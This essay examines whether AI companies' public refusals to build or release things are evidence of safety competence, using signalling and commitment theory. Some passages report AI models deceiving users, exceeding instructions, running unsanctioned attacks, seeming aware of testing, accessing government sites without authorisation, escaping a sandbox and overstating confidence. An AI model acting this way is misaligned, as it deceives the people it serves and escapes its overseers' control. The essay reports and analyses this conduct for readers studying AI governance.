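# Refusal lists as evidence of competence in AI safety claims

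## What a refusal list is and what it is taken to prove

A refusal list is the set of things that an AI company publicly says it will not build, sell, release or permit. Few companies keep the whole list in one place, so outsiders have to assemble it from statements of principle, usage policies, safety frameworks, customer contracts and press announcements. Google published one of the best-known early examples in 2018, when it named kinds of weapons and surveillance systems that it would not build.

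The same companies publish many more capability claims, which are statements about what their systems can do, usually backed by a benchmark score or a demonstration. Some observers think refusals are the better guide to safety. They reason that any company can advertise strengths, but one that announces what it won't do must have some idea of where its product fails and care enough to lose a sale over it. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026), a magazine column, calls AI companies' new readiness to turn things down "one of the more encouraging developments" in the field. That may be right about some refusals, but the word "refusal" covers very different acts.

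### Four kinds of refusal

A use ban is a rule that prohibits customers, or the company itself, from using a model in a certain way. Most use bans are in acceptable use policies, the legally binding terms that customers accept when they get the model. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, went through the policies of 30 developers line by line and found 127 distinct bans. Seven of the developers explicitly banned weapons-related content. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 69 bans, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six.

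A longer list is not necessarily a stricter one. Developers that let anyone download their models can rarely see what people do with the copies, yet they averaged 24.5 bans, compared with 20 for developers that keep their models on their own servers. One explanation Klyman offers is that a ban nobody can enforce is easier to add. Some bans also have little to do with public safety. For example, 16 of the 30 developers forbade customers to build a competing service.

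A pause pledge is a promise to stop training or release if a model reaches a stated danger level before the safeguards are ready. Companies make these pledges in frontier safety frameworks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as voluntary documents on how a developer plans to evaluate, monitor and control its most advanced systems. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" when a model reaches the level it calls Critical without adequate safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, partly because the model had built an attack that escaped a web browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company then tightened its protections, paused internal work that did not yet comply with them, and released the model in September.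 A company can therefore keep its pledge and still release a model that has reached the danger level, as long as adequate safeguards are in place first.

How much a refusal list proves depends heavily on its wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies, gave none of them more than 50% for its commitment to halt, and eight got 25% or less. Elon Musk's company xAI, for instance, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which lets the company decide both whether the risks meet that condition and whether to act.

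A withheld model is a finished model that its maker does not release, or releases only to selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for a model it did not intend to offer to the public. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access so that they could repair their own software first. In September Google also kept a model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public "for now", according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

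Finally, a company can stay out of a line of business. Axon, the leading maker of police body cameras, could have sold cameras that recognise faces. In June 2019 its chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that Axon would "not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time" (quoted in *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment*, 2019).

### Refusals by companies and refusals by models

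People in a company make all of these decisions, whereas in a model refusal a chatbot declines a user's request, for example for working malware. Klyman distinguishes acceptable use policies, which bind users, from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model produces. Developers connect the two by training a model to turn down requests that the use policy forbids, or by filtering its answers.

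A model's refusals are only loosely connected to its maker's, though. Users get around a model's training with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to draw out forbidden help, and models also decline harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. OpenAI measures both failings in its system card for GPT-6 Astra and treats fewer needless refusals as an improvement. A model that declines a lot may therefore just have a clumsy filter, and its refusals tell an observer little about what its maker would turn down when refusing would hurt its business. A model's refusal also fails when somebody finds the right prompt, while a company's refusal ends when its executives change their minds.

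### What people conclude from a refusal

In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People have drawn four conclusions from refusals like this one, often without distinguishing between them.

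A refusal list is taken partly as evidence of competence, meaning that the company knows where its system fails and can act on that knowledge. The GPT-6.1 case supports this fairly directly. OpenAI's tests caught a fault, the company described it publicly, and somebody with the authority to cancel an October launch did so. The refusal doesn't show how many other faults the tests missed.

Another claim is that the company is willing to give up money for safety. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for this, noting that it lost a launch just before its annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected cynics to call the announcement a stunt to excite investors, and replied that investors had lately been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. There is stronger support for the cynics'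 view in other cases. The Reason column, though friendly, found "no shortage of self-interest" in Anthropic's handling of Mythos, since a limited release slows copying by rivals and makes the company look like a responsible steward. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has described Anthropic's safety commitments as a "veneer of safety" that the company used to market itself.

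Even a large and genuine sacrifice does not establish a company's reason for making it. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the company gave up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He presents this as a defence of America's lead in AI, and a company could care deeply about that aim and still be careless about its models.

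Predicting what the company will do next time from what it did this time is a further step. Jackson wrote that OpenAI had made the right call that week, but that it was "idiotic" to rely on it and its competitors to keep doing so, because each of them gains so much from having the best model on the market. OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model while working on the faults that had ruled this one out. Outsiders could rely only on OpenAI's own statements about how that would go.

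The most ambitious conclusion is that the system is safe, but GPT-6.1 shows that a company can be competent even when its system is very unsafe. OpenAI knew the model's limits, namely that it deceived people and exceeded its instructions. To the extent that the refusal is evidence of this knowledge, it is also evidence that the model was unsafe.

The credit for withholding one model also does not extend to the company's other products. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, published findings on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. Jackson reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, including creating fake identities to deceive software developers. OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, had found Astra better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised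 scope. A withheld model can still do harm, because companies run their models internally long before launch. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week before the GPT-6.1 announcement, after disclosing incidents that included AI agents accessing government websites without authorisation.

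### Reliability grounds and values grounds

How much a refusal reveals about competence depends on the reason behind it. A company may refuse a job on reliability grounds, because it thinks the system is not good enough, or on values grounds, because it thinks nobody should do the job. Asking whether a better system would remove the objection distinguishes the two.

In one statement, Amodei ruled out mass domestic surveillance as "incompatible with democratic values" and fully autonomous weapons because current AI is "simply not reliable enough" for them. Progress in AI would weaken his objection to the weapons but strengthen his objection to surveillance, because he worries that powerful AI can assemble scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life.

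Only a refusal on reliability grounds can be evidence of technical competence. A company can sincerely reject mass surveillance without ever having tested its model. If it refuses because the system is unreliable, it makes a claim that may be true or false, and outsiders can ask for the error rates. They may not get them, and a company can claim unreliability without having measured anything. Axon's decision was backed by its outside AI Ethics Board, which found face recognition "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use on body-worn cameras". The Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* describes a year of meetings and research before that finding, with particular concern about unequal performance across races and genders.

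The grounds for a refusal also matter for prediction, since a refusal based on poor reliability stops applying once the technology is reliable enough. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras that look for the faces of about 7,000 people on a watch list. Ada Derana's news story *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025) describes the technology as "shunned as too intrusive", which is a values objection. On that reading, Axon went back on its word. Under the board's actual wording, the question is whether the cameras had become accurate enough in the meantime. Smith's statement allowed both readings, since it cited "serious ethical concerns" first and technological limitations after them.

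Claude Mythos Preview fits neither description well. Anthropic held it back because it was too good at a task that criminals also want to do. This kind of refusal does rest on testing, but the tests measure the model's strength. The refusal also advertises the model, since calling it too dangerous to sell is a claim about its capability.

### Why capability is easier to show than safety

Capability claims have a great advantage as evidence because a company can demonstrate them. It can prove that a model can break into a computer network by having it break into one, and outsiders can repeat the test and measure the results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside evaluator Irregular, the model averaged 100% success both in simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 94% and 85%, respectively.

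Safety is mostly the absence of something. The claim is that a model will not do certain things, over all the requests that anyone will ever send it, and no run of good behaviour completes the proof. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That is a comparison between two models, and a useful one. But suppose a model had gone through 54,000 tasks with no failure at all. A standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true failure rate, at 95% confidence, at about three divided by the number of trials:

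3 / 54,000 = 1 in 18,000

A service that handled a million tasks a day could still produce about 55 failures daily. The rule assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the model behaves the same in both. The second assumption is doubtful for a model that can tell when someone is testing it, and the British testers noted that Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. OpenAI added a caution to the system card a few days after launch: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

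Capability tests have the same weakness when their results are negative. Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on "fully hardened" targets, whereas OpenAI reported that the model had found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to take full control of it. The two may have meant different things by "hardened", but one successful attack is stronger evidence of what the model can do than any number of tests that found none.

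A high capability score can be excellent evidence of what a model can do without being evidence of safety. In cybersecurity, a high score may even be evidence against safety. Irregular concluded from its results that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. A refusal is not a measurement, and if it is useful as evidence, that is because the people who made the decision have seen tests, incidents and internal arguments that outsiders have not, so their decision may reveal some of what they know. How much it reveals depends partly on what they lose by refusing, which is the subject of the theory of costly signals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines these as statements or actions that the sender cannot back down from without losing something.

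Refusals are used to support claims about a company's competence, its motives, its future conduct and the safety of its systems, and each claim needs different evidence. A refusal counts as evidence of competence only if it names a specific failure that others can look for. Judging motive requires knowing how much the company gave up by refusing and whether it gained something else in return. Predicting conduct requires a track record of what the company, and others under the same commercial pressure, did with earlier refusals once keeping them hurt business. The safety of a system has to be assessed by testing that system, despite the gaps in such tests, and a refusal can at most give an outsider some reason to trust or distrust the people who ran the tests.

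## When declining to do something tells an outsider anything

An outsider learns something from a refusal only if a different kind of company would have acted differently. If careful and careless AI companies all turn down the same job, they pool, meaning that outsiders can't tell them apart. They separate if only the careful ones turn it down. Most of the theory about when this happens comes from economics papers of the 1970s and early 1980s on job applicants, advisers and salesmen. Much of it applies to AI companies, but it often assumes that observers eventually learn the truth, which they may never do when a job is refused.

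### What makes a signal hard to fake

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell good applicants from bad ones before hiring them. In his numerical example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the rest 2. The employer can't see which is which, but can see each applicant's level of education. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but each unit costs the weaker applicants 1 and the stronger ones half as much, counting effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least r units of education and 1 to everyone else.

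- Weaker applicants skip the education if 1 > 2 − r, which means r must be above 1.
- Stronger applicants get it if 2 − r/2 > 1, which means r must be below 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. At 1.5, for instance, a weaker applicant gets 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, while a stronger one gets 1.25 by studying. Everybody meets a requirement below 1 and nobody meets one above 2, so in both cases the employer learns nothing.

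A signal is informative only if it costs less for the better sender, a condition Spence calls the "critical assumption." If education cost all workers the same, they would all make the same choice, however high the price. A company that turns down a $200 million contract makes a large sacrifice, but a careless company would lose the same amount by turning it down. Any difference between the two has to come from what each thinks would happen if it accepted.

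Spence adds that a characteristic can be a signal for only some jobs, because its cost may vary with one ability but not another. Similarly, a refusal on values grounds can let outsiders distinguish companies by their values but not by their competence.

### A contract worth 200

Suppose a contract would pay an AI lab 200, but the lab would lose 1,000 if its system failed on the job. If the lab declines, it gains a reputation for restraint worth 100 to it. Spence left reputation out of his model because job applicants are rarely in the market long enough to build one, but the leading AI companies are few and deal with the same public year after year.

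| Lab | Failure risk it assumes | Expected gain from accepting | Gain from declining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested its system and found it weak | 15% | 200 − 150 = 50 | 100 | Declines |
| Never tested its system | 1% | 200 − 10 = 190 | 100 | Accepts |
| Tested its system and found it sound | 1% | 200 − 10 = 190 | 100 | Accepts |

The lab that knows its system is bad is the one that declines. Its refusal is equally good evidence that it tested the system and that the system isn't safe for this job. The lab with the sound system accepts, so outsiders can't distinguish it from the lab that never tested anything. If the untested system also fails 15% of the time, its maker expects to gain 190 but will gain only 50 on average, less than if it had declined.

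With these numbers, a lab declines whenever it puts the failure risk above 10%, since that is where 200 − 1,000 × risk falls below 100. If public admiration for restraint made declining worth 195, all three labs would decline, including the one that had tested nothing. Praise for refusals therefore makes them more common and less informative. A refusal on reliability grounds also depends on how much of the harm the lab would bear. If it would bear only 300 of the 1,000 in damage, with the rest falling on strangers, the lab with the weak system would expect 200 − 45 = 155 and would accept.

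The refusal shows only what the lab believes about the risk. A lab that had run no tests and guessed 15% would also decline, so it helps when a company names the failure it found. If a lab tests every system, its decisions to sell can also be informative, because an outsider who knows this can conclude that any system it sells has passed. In this example, though, passing means only that the lab thinks the risk is below 10%, and a 10% risk would be alarming for most products.

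### How far one refusal should move an observer

Real companies are less predictable than the three labs, so a refusal shifts the odds without settling the matter. Suppose an observer thinks a company is as likely to be careful as careless. Careful companies refuse a certain kind of job 80% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time. The company refuses. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is careful is the share of all refusals that come from careful companies:

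0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

Now suppose careless companies have noticed that refusing is good publicity, and they refuse 70% of the time:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) = 53%

The company has done the same thing in both cases, and the careful companies have not changed. But the signal's value depends on the ratio of the careful companies' refusal rate to that of the others. Imitation has reduced that ratio from 4:1 to 8:7, so the signal has lost nearly all its value.

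Once imitation makes refusals common, an outsider can learn more from an acceptance than from a refusal. Careful companies accept 20% of the time and careless imitators 30%, so an acceptance lowers the probability that a company is careful from 50% to 40%, while a refusal raises it by only three points.

The same arithmetic shows why the length of a refusal list is a poor measure of how careful a company is. Suppose a list bans a use that no customer has ever offered to pay for. Careful and careless companies both lose nothing by adding the ban, so both add it, and the ratio is 1 to 1. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a company is careful will still be at 50% after a hundred such items. Even if careful companies were 2% more likely to include each item, twenty items would raise the probability only to about 60%, whereas two refusals with a ratio of 4 to 1 each would raise it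 to 94%.

Both sums are valid only if the items are independent. Companies read each other's policies and lawyers reuse wording, so a list of twenty bans may reflect one decision to copy a template. Some bans also exist for commercial reasons, like the ones Klyman found on building a competing service. The length of a list is less informative than whether anyone ever offered to pay the company for something it bans, and what the company did then.

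### Talk that costs nothing

When a company publishes a refusal, it has often given up nothing yet. A start-up with no military customers, for example, loses no existing business by renouncing military work. Game theorists call this kind of statement "cheap talk", and in theory it can still tell outsiders something.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something, a receiver who must act on it, and messages that cost nothing. They found that the sender tells the truth only roughly. In equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports which interval the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two parties' interests get closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist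 and repaired it. The theorem itself was correct.)

Suppose the danger of an AI model is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A regulator wants to set safeguards at a strictness equal to the danger, and the company always wants them 10 points looser. The regulator can't believe exact reports, because if it did, a company whose model has a danger of 60 would report 50. But it can believe vaguer reports, where the company says "moderate" when the danger is below 70 and "high" when it is above. The regulator responds to each message with the middle of its range, 35 or 85. A company at exactly 70 would like a strictness of 60, which is equally far from both, so companies on either side of the line have no reason to lie.

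If the company wanted safeguards only 5 points looser, three messages could be believable, with the dividing lines at about 53 and 87. If it wanted them at least 25 points looser, its statements would carry no information, a situation game theorists call babbling.

In the 10-point case, "high" is more precise than "moderate" because it covers only 30 points of the scale instead of 70. The company would rather not raise alarm, so its warnings let the regulator estimate the danger more precisely than its reassurances do. This supports giving some weight to a company's admissions even when making them does it no direct harm. Warnings lose some of this advantage when they also make the product look good, as when Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as too good at finding security flaws to release.

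All of this requires the sender to want different responses to different truths. A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare contrasts the adviser in this model with a job applicant who tells an employer "I'm a good employee". Good and bad applicants both want the employer to believe that, so the employer learns nothing from hearing it. "We take safety seriously" is uninformative for the same reason.

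### Silence about something that could be checked

A different kind of model applies when outsiders can check what a company tells them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier work into models of cheap talk, where the sender can say anything, and models of verifiable disclosure, where the sender can keep quiet but can't lie.

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) explains disclosure with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are in it, and buyers can count them for free after the sale. If the seller is silent, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller promises at least six, there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Buyers assume the lowest number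 consistent with the seller's claim, so the seller can do no better than disclose the exact number.

This reasoning helps in reading vague pledges. xAI wrote only that it "may" shut down a dangerous system. A reader following Grossman would treat that as no promise, since a company willing to promise more could have written "will". The reasoning fits pledges imperfectly because they concern future conduct, which nobody can count afterwards like apples in a box. But anyone can read the wording, and a company willing to commit can easily write something stronger.

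Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who has several facts about a product and may conceal any of them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism," and the salesman responds with full disclosure. Milgrom points out that this result assumes buyers can detect when the salesman is holding something back, so that they can in effect check even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

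The argument also changes in Milgrom's second version, where the buyer can take in only a few facts and the salesman shows the most favourable ones, up to that limit. The buyer then assumes that every fact left out is no better than the worst fact shown. A launch announcement with five benchmark scores fits this version well. If the company ran fifty comparable tests, a sceptical reader should assume that the other 45 results were no better than the weakest of the five.

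For AI safety, the assumption most likely to fail is that the seller knows the answer. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Suppose instead that half of all sellers have never counted, and that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Sellers who haven't counted have to stay silent, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average. A seller who has counted 20 can now stay silent too, because buyers can't tell the two kinds of seller apart. A seller who has counted about 41 apples is indifferent between speaking and staying silent. Those who have counted fewer stay silent, and buyers rightly expect a silent seller's box to hold about 41 on average.

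When many companies skip a safety test, a company that ran it and got a bad result can hide the result and face only a small penalty. A company might even prefer not to run the test. Requiring companies to disclose which tests they have run, even without the results, would restore much of the pressure to disclose in Grossman's original example.

Grossman also proposes warranties for cases where nobody can verify quality but anyone can see a breakdown. A seller who offers less than a full warranty appears to be hiding something. An AI company could similarly accept liability for defined failures. But the untested lab in the contract example would readily sign such a warranty, because it believes its failure risk is 1%. The warranty would compensate the lab's victims without revealing that the lab had never checked that risk.

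### Companies that do not bother to signal

A missing refusal could in principle be a sign of strength. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To call this countersignalling in *Too cool for school?* (2002). Their example is a job interview in which weak, medium and strong candidates are worth 400, 700 and 900. The medium and strong candidates both had good school grades, and the employer will also hear from a former boss. The boss praises the strong candidates, criticises the weak ones, and is equally likely to praise or criticise the medium ones.

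Suppose employers believe that only medium candidates mention their grades. A medium candidate who mentions them gets 700. One who keeps quiet is equally likely to be taken for strong or weak and gets 650 on average, so mentioning them is better. A strong candidate is sure of a good reference and gets 900 by keeping quiet, but only 700 by mentioning grades. Weak candidates keep quiet as long as lying would cost them at least 300. Strong and weak candidates therefore both keep quiet, and the employer tells them apart by the reference.

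The pattern holds even if the boss misjudges a quarter of the strong and weak candidates, since a strong candidate still expects 712.5 from silence, just above 700. Feltovich and colleagues also ran an experiment in 1995 with two versions of such a game. Subjects at first played both versions almost the same way. Those in the version with extra information then learned to countersignal often, while strong senders in the ordinary version almost never did.

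By this logic, an AI company with an excellent safety record might not bother with a long refusal list, and an outsider would be wrong to mark it down for that. But this explanation works only if outsiders have independent evidence of the company's safety, equivalent to the boss's reference, and anyone who offers the explanation should be able to point to that evidence. Where there is little outside testing, outsiders can't tell a very good company with a short list from a very bad one. The best-known cases don't fit the pattern either. Anthropic, which has made safety central to its public image, had far more bans than the average developer in Klyman's count.

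### Four ways to make a promise cost something

If promises that are easy to make tell outsiders little, a company that means its promise will want to give up or risk something to back it. The standard account of how to do this comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who in 1997 described two ways for a state to show that it is willing to fight. It can sink costs, by spending money up front that it can't recover, or tie its hands, by making a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon.

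Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these differ in two respects, namely when the sender pays and whether the bill depends on what the sender does later. Combining the two gives four possibilities, and Fearon had covered only two of them. Translated to a company that promises not to do something, they look like this:

| Mechanism | When the company pays | Does keeping the promise change the bill? | Example |
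|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A contract clause with a penalty |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Sales lost by delaying a finished model |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Fees for several years of outside audits |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, it recovers money by keeping the promise | A deposit that a third party holds |

Quek's example of instalment costs is the upkeep of a nuclear base that a state has built abroad to show it will defend an ally. The weakness of instalment costs is that the sender may stop paying them. A company can cancel next year's audit unless something else commits it to going ahead.

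Quek also tested how credible people find each kind of signal. With sunk costs, instalment costs and tied hands, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a costless one, and only a high cost raised credibility. With reducible costs, even a small cost raised it. These results show whether an audience believes a signal, not whether it should.

CSET's brief *Decoding Intentions* applies the four mechanisms to AI. It counts public commitments to test models as tying hands, investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost, continuing verification of AI systems as an instalment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. These labels are reasonable, but they don't establish that the signals separate one kind of sender from another. Interpretable models may be easier to debug and sell, so a company with no interest in safety could make the same investment. Spence's condition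 still applies, so each example needs a reason why it would cost the wrong sender more.

CSET also warns that companies may think about these costs differently from governments. A minister may regard a public promise as binding because voters will remember it, while a company may treat the same promise as marketing it can revise next year.

### From resolve to restraint

Fearon models states that want to convince others they will do something, whereas a refusal is a promise not to do something. Patell and Guest (2026) adapt his model to such promises in *Demonstrating Restraint*, but they apply it to the United States rather than to a company. In their scenario, American AI might one day be powerful enough to threaten the survival of rival states, which could lead them to attack first. The United States would then benefit from proving that it wouldn't use such an advantage, even if it had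 one.

The costs that make a signal credible depend on whether a state is signaling resolve or restraint. When a state signals resolve, sinking costs can separate determined states from bluffers, because a determined state cares more about the prize and will give up more for it. When a state signals restraint, the dishonest sender has more to gain. A restrained state wants its rivals' trust to avoid a war. An aggressive state also wants to avoid the war, but it wants the chance to exploit everyone afterwards as well.

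The same problem arises for companies. Suppose public trust is worth 100 to an honest company and 160 to an opportunist, which plans to collect an extra 60 by breaking its promise once everyone relies on it. An upfront sacrifice would have to exceed 160 to deter the opportunist, but the honest company won't give up more than 100, so no such sacrifice can distinguish the two. Patell and Guest conclude that an aggressive state would always be willing to copy a restrained one's sunk costs, and they make the same objection to instalment costs.

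A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty is above 60, the opportunist does best by keeping its word, and the honest company never pays anything. Both companies will make the promise, so an observer still can't tell which one is honest, but this matters less because both now have a reason to keep it. Patell and Guest distinguish actions that convey information about the sender from actions that change what the sender will later want to do or be able to do.

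It is difficult to keep the penalty large enough. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift" problem, in which the gains from breaking a promise grow until they far exceed penalties that once looked severe. If the opportunist's extra profit rises from 60 to 600, a penalty of 100 no longer deters it. There is also a "type shift" problem. The people in charge change and so do their aims, so even a sincere signal is weak evidence about their successors.

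They consider reducible costs among the more promising options, because a sender who forfeits a deposit loses it whether or not anybody's reputation suffers. But a sender who gets the deposit back on a fixed date can wait for that date. They suggest, for example, keeping AI chips in another country, where the owner can use them remotely and the host can seize them after a breach.

A stronger measure is a foreclosure guarantee, Patell and Guest's term for an action that makes the forbidden conduct impossible or very difficult. For AI, this could mean building systems that lack a dangerous ability, or that refuse to use it even when the operator asks. Patell and Guest acknowledge that developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, that outsiders can't easily confirm that no secret system exists, and that anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can cheaply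 remove its trained refusals. The last problem matters particularly for companies, because the company that promises restraint usually holds the weights.

Partial measures can still be worthwhile. In Patell and Guest's setting, rivals aren't sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage or that it would abuse one, so a modest increase in confidence could prevent an attack. An insurer or a regulator deciding whether to inspect a company might likewise need only enough evidence to choose between two courses of action.

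### What honesty costs the honest

An ideal signal hurts only dishonest senders. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this ideal is much easier to reach for threats than for reassurance. A state that intends to fight loses nothing by saying so publicly, since it will never have to back down. A state with peaceful intentions usually has to give something up to show them. If it cuts its army, it becomes less threatening to the state it wants to reassure, but also more vulnerable to third parties.

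Honest states therefore avoid gestures that require large sacrifices and choose easier ones, which dishonest states can copy. An AI company faces a similar trade-off when it turns down profitable work, because this leaves it with less money than its rivals for computing power and staff, including safety staff. So even well-meaning companies have good reasons to avoid the refusals that would distinguish them. Yoder's argument could explain why refusal lists fill up with items that require no sacrifice, even if nobody is lying.

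The contract example is an exception because the lab that found a 15% failure risk was better off declining, by 100 to 50, so it lost nothing on balance by signaling honestly. Refusing on reliability grounds can protect a company, but refusing on values grounds usually doesn't, because the forbidden use might work perfectly and pay very well. Yoder's problem is therefore worse for values refusals, and outsiders should expect fewer expensive ones.

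Yoder adds that observers often can't tell which issue is behind a cooperative act, or whether the issue matters much to them. A state may concede something it never cared about and present the concession as evidence that it is peaceful. Observers face the same difficulty with Anthropic's decision to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

### How well models of states fit companies

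Some of the pessimism in this literature depends on there being no authority above states, whereas companies are subject to courts. A customer can enforce a use ban written into a contract, and Milgrom cites truth-in-advertising laws as one reason a salesman might be unable to misreport facts. A company can therefore bind itself more firmly than a state can if it makes its promise in a form that a court will enforce, but most refusals on company websites are not in that form.

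Repeat business is another restraint. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, describes an earlier model by the economists Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high because cheating would put the profits from future sales at risk. The same reasoning could keep a company to its refusals, but the customer who pays for a forbidden use won't object, so other customers would have to find out about the breach and mind enough to leave.

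Companies, like states, may face little punishment for breaking a reassurance. Yoder notes that voters tend to punish leaders less for breaking a reassurance than for abandoning a threat, and that in some experiments they don't punish it at all. Voters often want their country to have a reputation for toughness, so they object more to concessions than to shows of strength. Investors may also be reluctant to punish a company for dropping a refusal, since they can profit from the new business. Employees, outside campaigners and regulators may object, but their power over the company varies widely. The power shift problem also applies to companies, since one that pulls far ahead of its rivals has less to fear from customers who have nowhere else to go.

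The classic models fit AI companies worst in how they treat learning from results. Spence's employer hires people, sees how they perform, and corrects any false belief about what education shows, but a refused contract produces no performance to observe. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses this gap in a different setting, where an AI agent reports its confidence and a user decides whether to give it the task. The user sees the agent succeed or fail only after handing over the task, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by reporting low confidence, which leads the user to do the work instead.

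In Arghal and colleagues' two-period model, the user is unsure about both the agent's honesty and its ability, and fully honest reporting is never an equilibrium when the reports affect the outcome. If users believed that every report was honest, they would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so a strategic agent could exaggerate safely. Understating confidence benefits the agent only when users think that honest agents are in the minority. Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, so exaggeration was the greater problem in practice.

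The model concerns software agents, but a company that declines a contract also removes the evidence that would have tested its judgement. If it estimated that its system would fail 15% of the time, nobody will find out whether that was right, or whether the figure came from a year of trials or a guess. If another company takes the contract and has an accident, that is only weak evidence, since it used a different system. An outsider who wants to know whether the first company's refusal was well founded has to see the tests behind it.

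## Why promises to decline come undone, and what can hold them

A company can base a refusal on good tests, make it sincerely, and still reverse it a few years later. Economists call this time inconsistency. The best plan today includes a promise about future action, but when the time comes to keep it, the promiser would rather do something else. Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the classic account in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, with governments making the promises.

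Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, but would protect any houses that were already there. It announces that it will never pay for dams. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses exist, the government will prefer dams to floods, so they build, and the army's engineers then build levees. A law against building on the plain would prevent this. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains if anyone can copy it, but a government that cancelled patents for that reason would soon see few new inventions.

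The government in these examples isn't short-sighted, and its aims never change. Kydland and Prescott use two periods to explain the problem. A is the effect on public welfare of a small change in the later policy, taking what people did earlier as given. B is the effect on public welfare of people acting differently earlier because they expected that change.

- A government that plans in advance chooses the policy at which A + B = 0.
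- A government that decides when the time comes chooses the policy at which A = 0, because nobody can change the past.

The two choices match only if B is zero, meaning that nobody relied on the promise or that relying on it made no difference. Freedom to reconsider can also hurt the government itself. In Kydland and Prescott's best-known example, a government that picks the inflation rate each year gets more inflation than one bound to keep prices stable, and no less unemployment.

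When an AI company promises not to do a certain kind of work, engineers may join the company, customers may choose it and legislators may leave it alone because of that promise. By the time someone offers a large contract for that work, the company has already had these benefits and has to worry only about what those groups will do next.

### A refusal that lasts three years

Suppose a company promises to stay out of a market that is worth 10 in the first year and triples every year. If it broke the promise, it would lose reputation worth 200.

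| Year | Value of the market | Cost of breaking the promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 200 | Kept |
| 2 | 30 | 200 | Kept |
| 3 | 90 | 200 | Kept |
| 4 | 270 | 200 | Broken |

The company may have been sincere in year one, and its values need not have changed since. The table shows each year in isolation. An opportunistic company that foresaw year four might make the same promise to gain three years of public trust.

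An outsider doesn't know that the cost of breaking the promise is 200. Suppose the outsider thinks it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 400, and wants to know whether the promise would survive an offer of 270. The answer depends on the largest offer that the company has already turned down:

- With no offers so far, the chance is 130/400, or 32.5%.
- After it turns down 10, the chance is 130/390, or 33.3%.
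- After it turns down 90, the chance is 130/310, or 41.9%.
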